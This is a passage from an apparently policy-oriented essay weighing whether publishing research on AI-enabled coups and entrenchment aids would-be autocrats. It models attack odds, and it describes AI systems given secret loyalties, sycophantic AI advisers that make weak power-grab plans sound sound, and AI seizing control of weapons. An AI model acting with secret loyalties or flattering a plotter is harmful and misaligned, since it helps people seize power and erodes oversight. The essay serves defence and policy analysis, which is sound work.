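Foreign sponsors of coups have usually worked through local people with access. Davidson mentioned the "banana republic" coups, in which an American fruit company arranged for soldiers in a poorer country to overthrow the government. An intelligence service trying to corrupt another country's AI would similarly need an insider or a way into the AI developer's systems. Its experts have presumably already considered secret loyalties, so they would learn little from a public paper.

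### Why entrenchment needs different assumptions

The model fits a coup better than entrenchment, because a coup is a single attempt and its leaders may die or go to prison if it fails. A ruler who loses one court case or one vote in the legislature can usually try something else. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the ruler makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Defences that cut each attempt's chance by a fifth reduce this only to about 57%. A safeguard that makes failure more damaging to the ruler, and so deters some attempts, could help more.

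Hugo Chávez tried both routes, neither of which required a new idea. He led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and went to prison. He then won the presidency in 1998 and, over the following years, removed most of the checks on his power from inside the system.

A ruler could still learn something about entrenchment from research. Suppose political scientists showed that better rights for women tend to lead to democracy in the long run. An autocrat who had been willing to grant those rights for economic reasons might now refuse. This would be an idea hazard, and the government might benefit more than its opponents because it has more resources to act on the finding. But reformers in countries where they have influence could use the same finding to decide what to campaign for.

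Some entrenchment happens without a plotter, as Hadshar described in her interview with 80,000 Hours. In those cases, *c* has no meaning, and publication can help defenders without giving any adversary an idea.

### When an AI system has the idea first

AI advisers could raise the risk from every actor while reducing the share of it that publications add. In the original example, the paper reached a quarter of the leaders who had not considered a secret loyalty, which raised *c* from 0.2 to 0.4. If an AI adviser had already suggested the route to half of those leaders, *c* would be 0.6 before publication, and a paper that reached a quarter of the rest would raise it to 0.7. The break-even cut in *s* would fall from 50% to about 14%, which weakens the case against publishing, even though the adviser would have tripled the risk from leaders before the paper appeared.

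An adviser could also raise *s* by supplying technical detail that a paper left out and adapting it to the user's circumstances. How much this helps depends on what the user lacked. It could greatly help a general who commands loyal troops but doesn't understand AI, and do almost nothing for an outsider who has neither troops nor a model that anyone else uses. The outsider's position would change only if the AI could also provide the force, for instance by taking control of existing weapons.

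The effect on *w* is harder to predict. An honest adviser might tell an opportunist that the attempt would probably fail, or refuse to discuss it. A sycophantic one might make a poor plan sound much better than it was. It could also make a gradual power grab easier to justify by supplying a respectable reason for each step.

Restricting the AI adviser would then reduce the risk more than redacting a paper, especially for executives and heads of state, who could otherwise demand a version without safeguards. Davidson and colleagues recommend logging the use of such versions, requiring more than one person to approve access, or not training them. They also recommend sharing general strategic capabilities widely, with the public if that is safe and otherwise with legislators, auditors and many people inside the AI companies. Sharing would expose more people to the idea of a power grab, but most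 of them would have little chance of carrying one out, and some could use the same advice to stop one.
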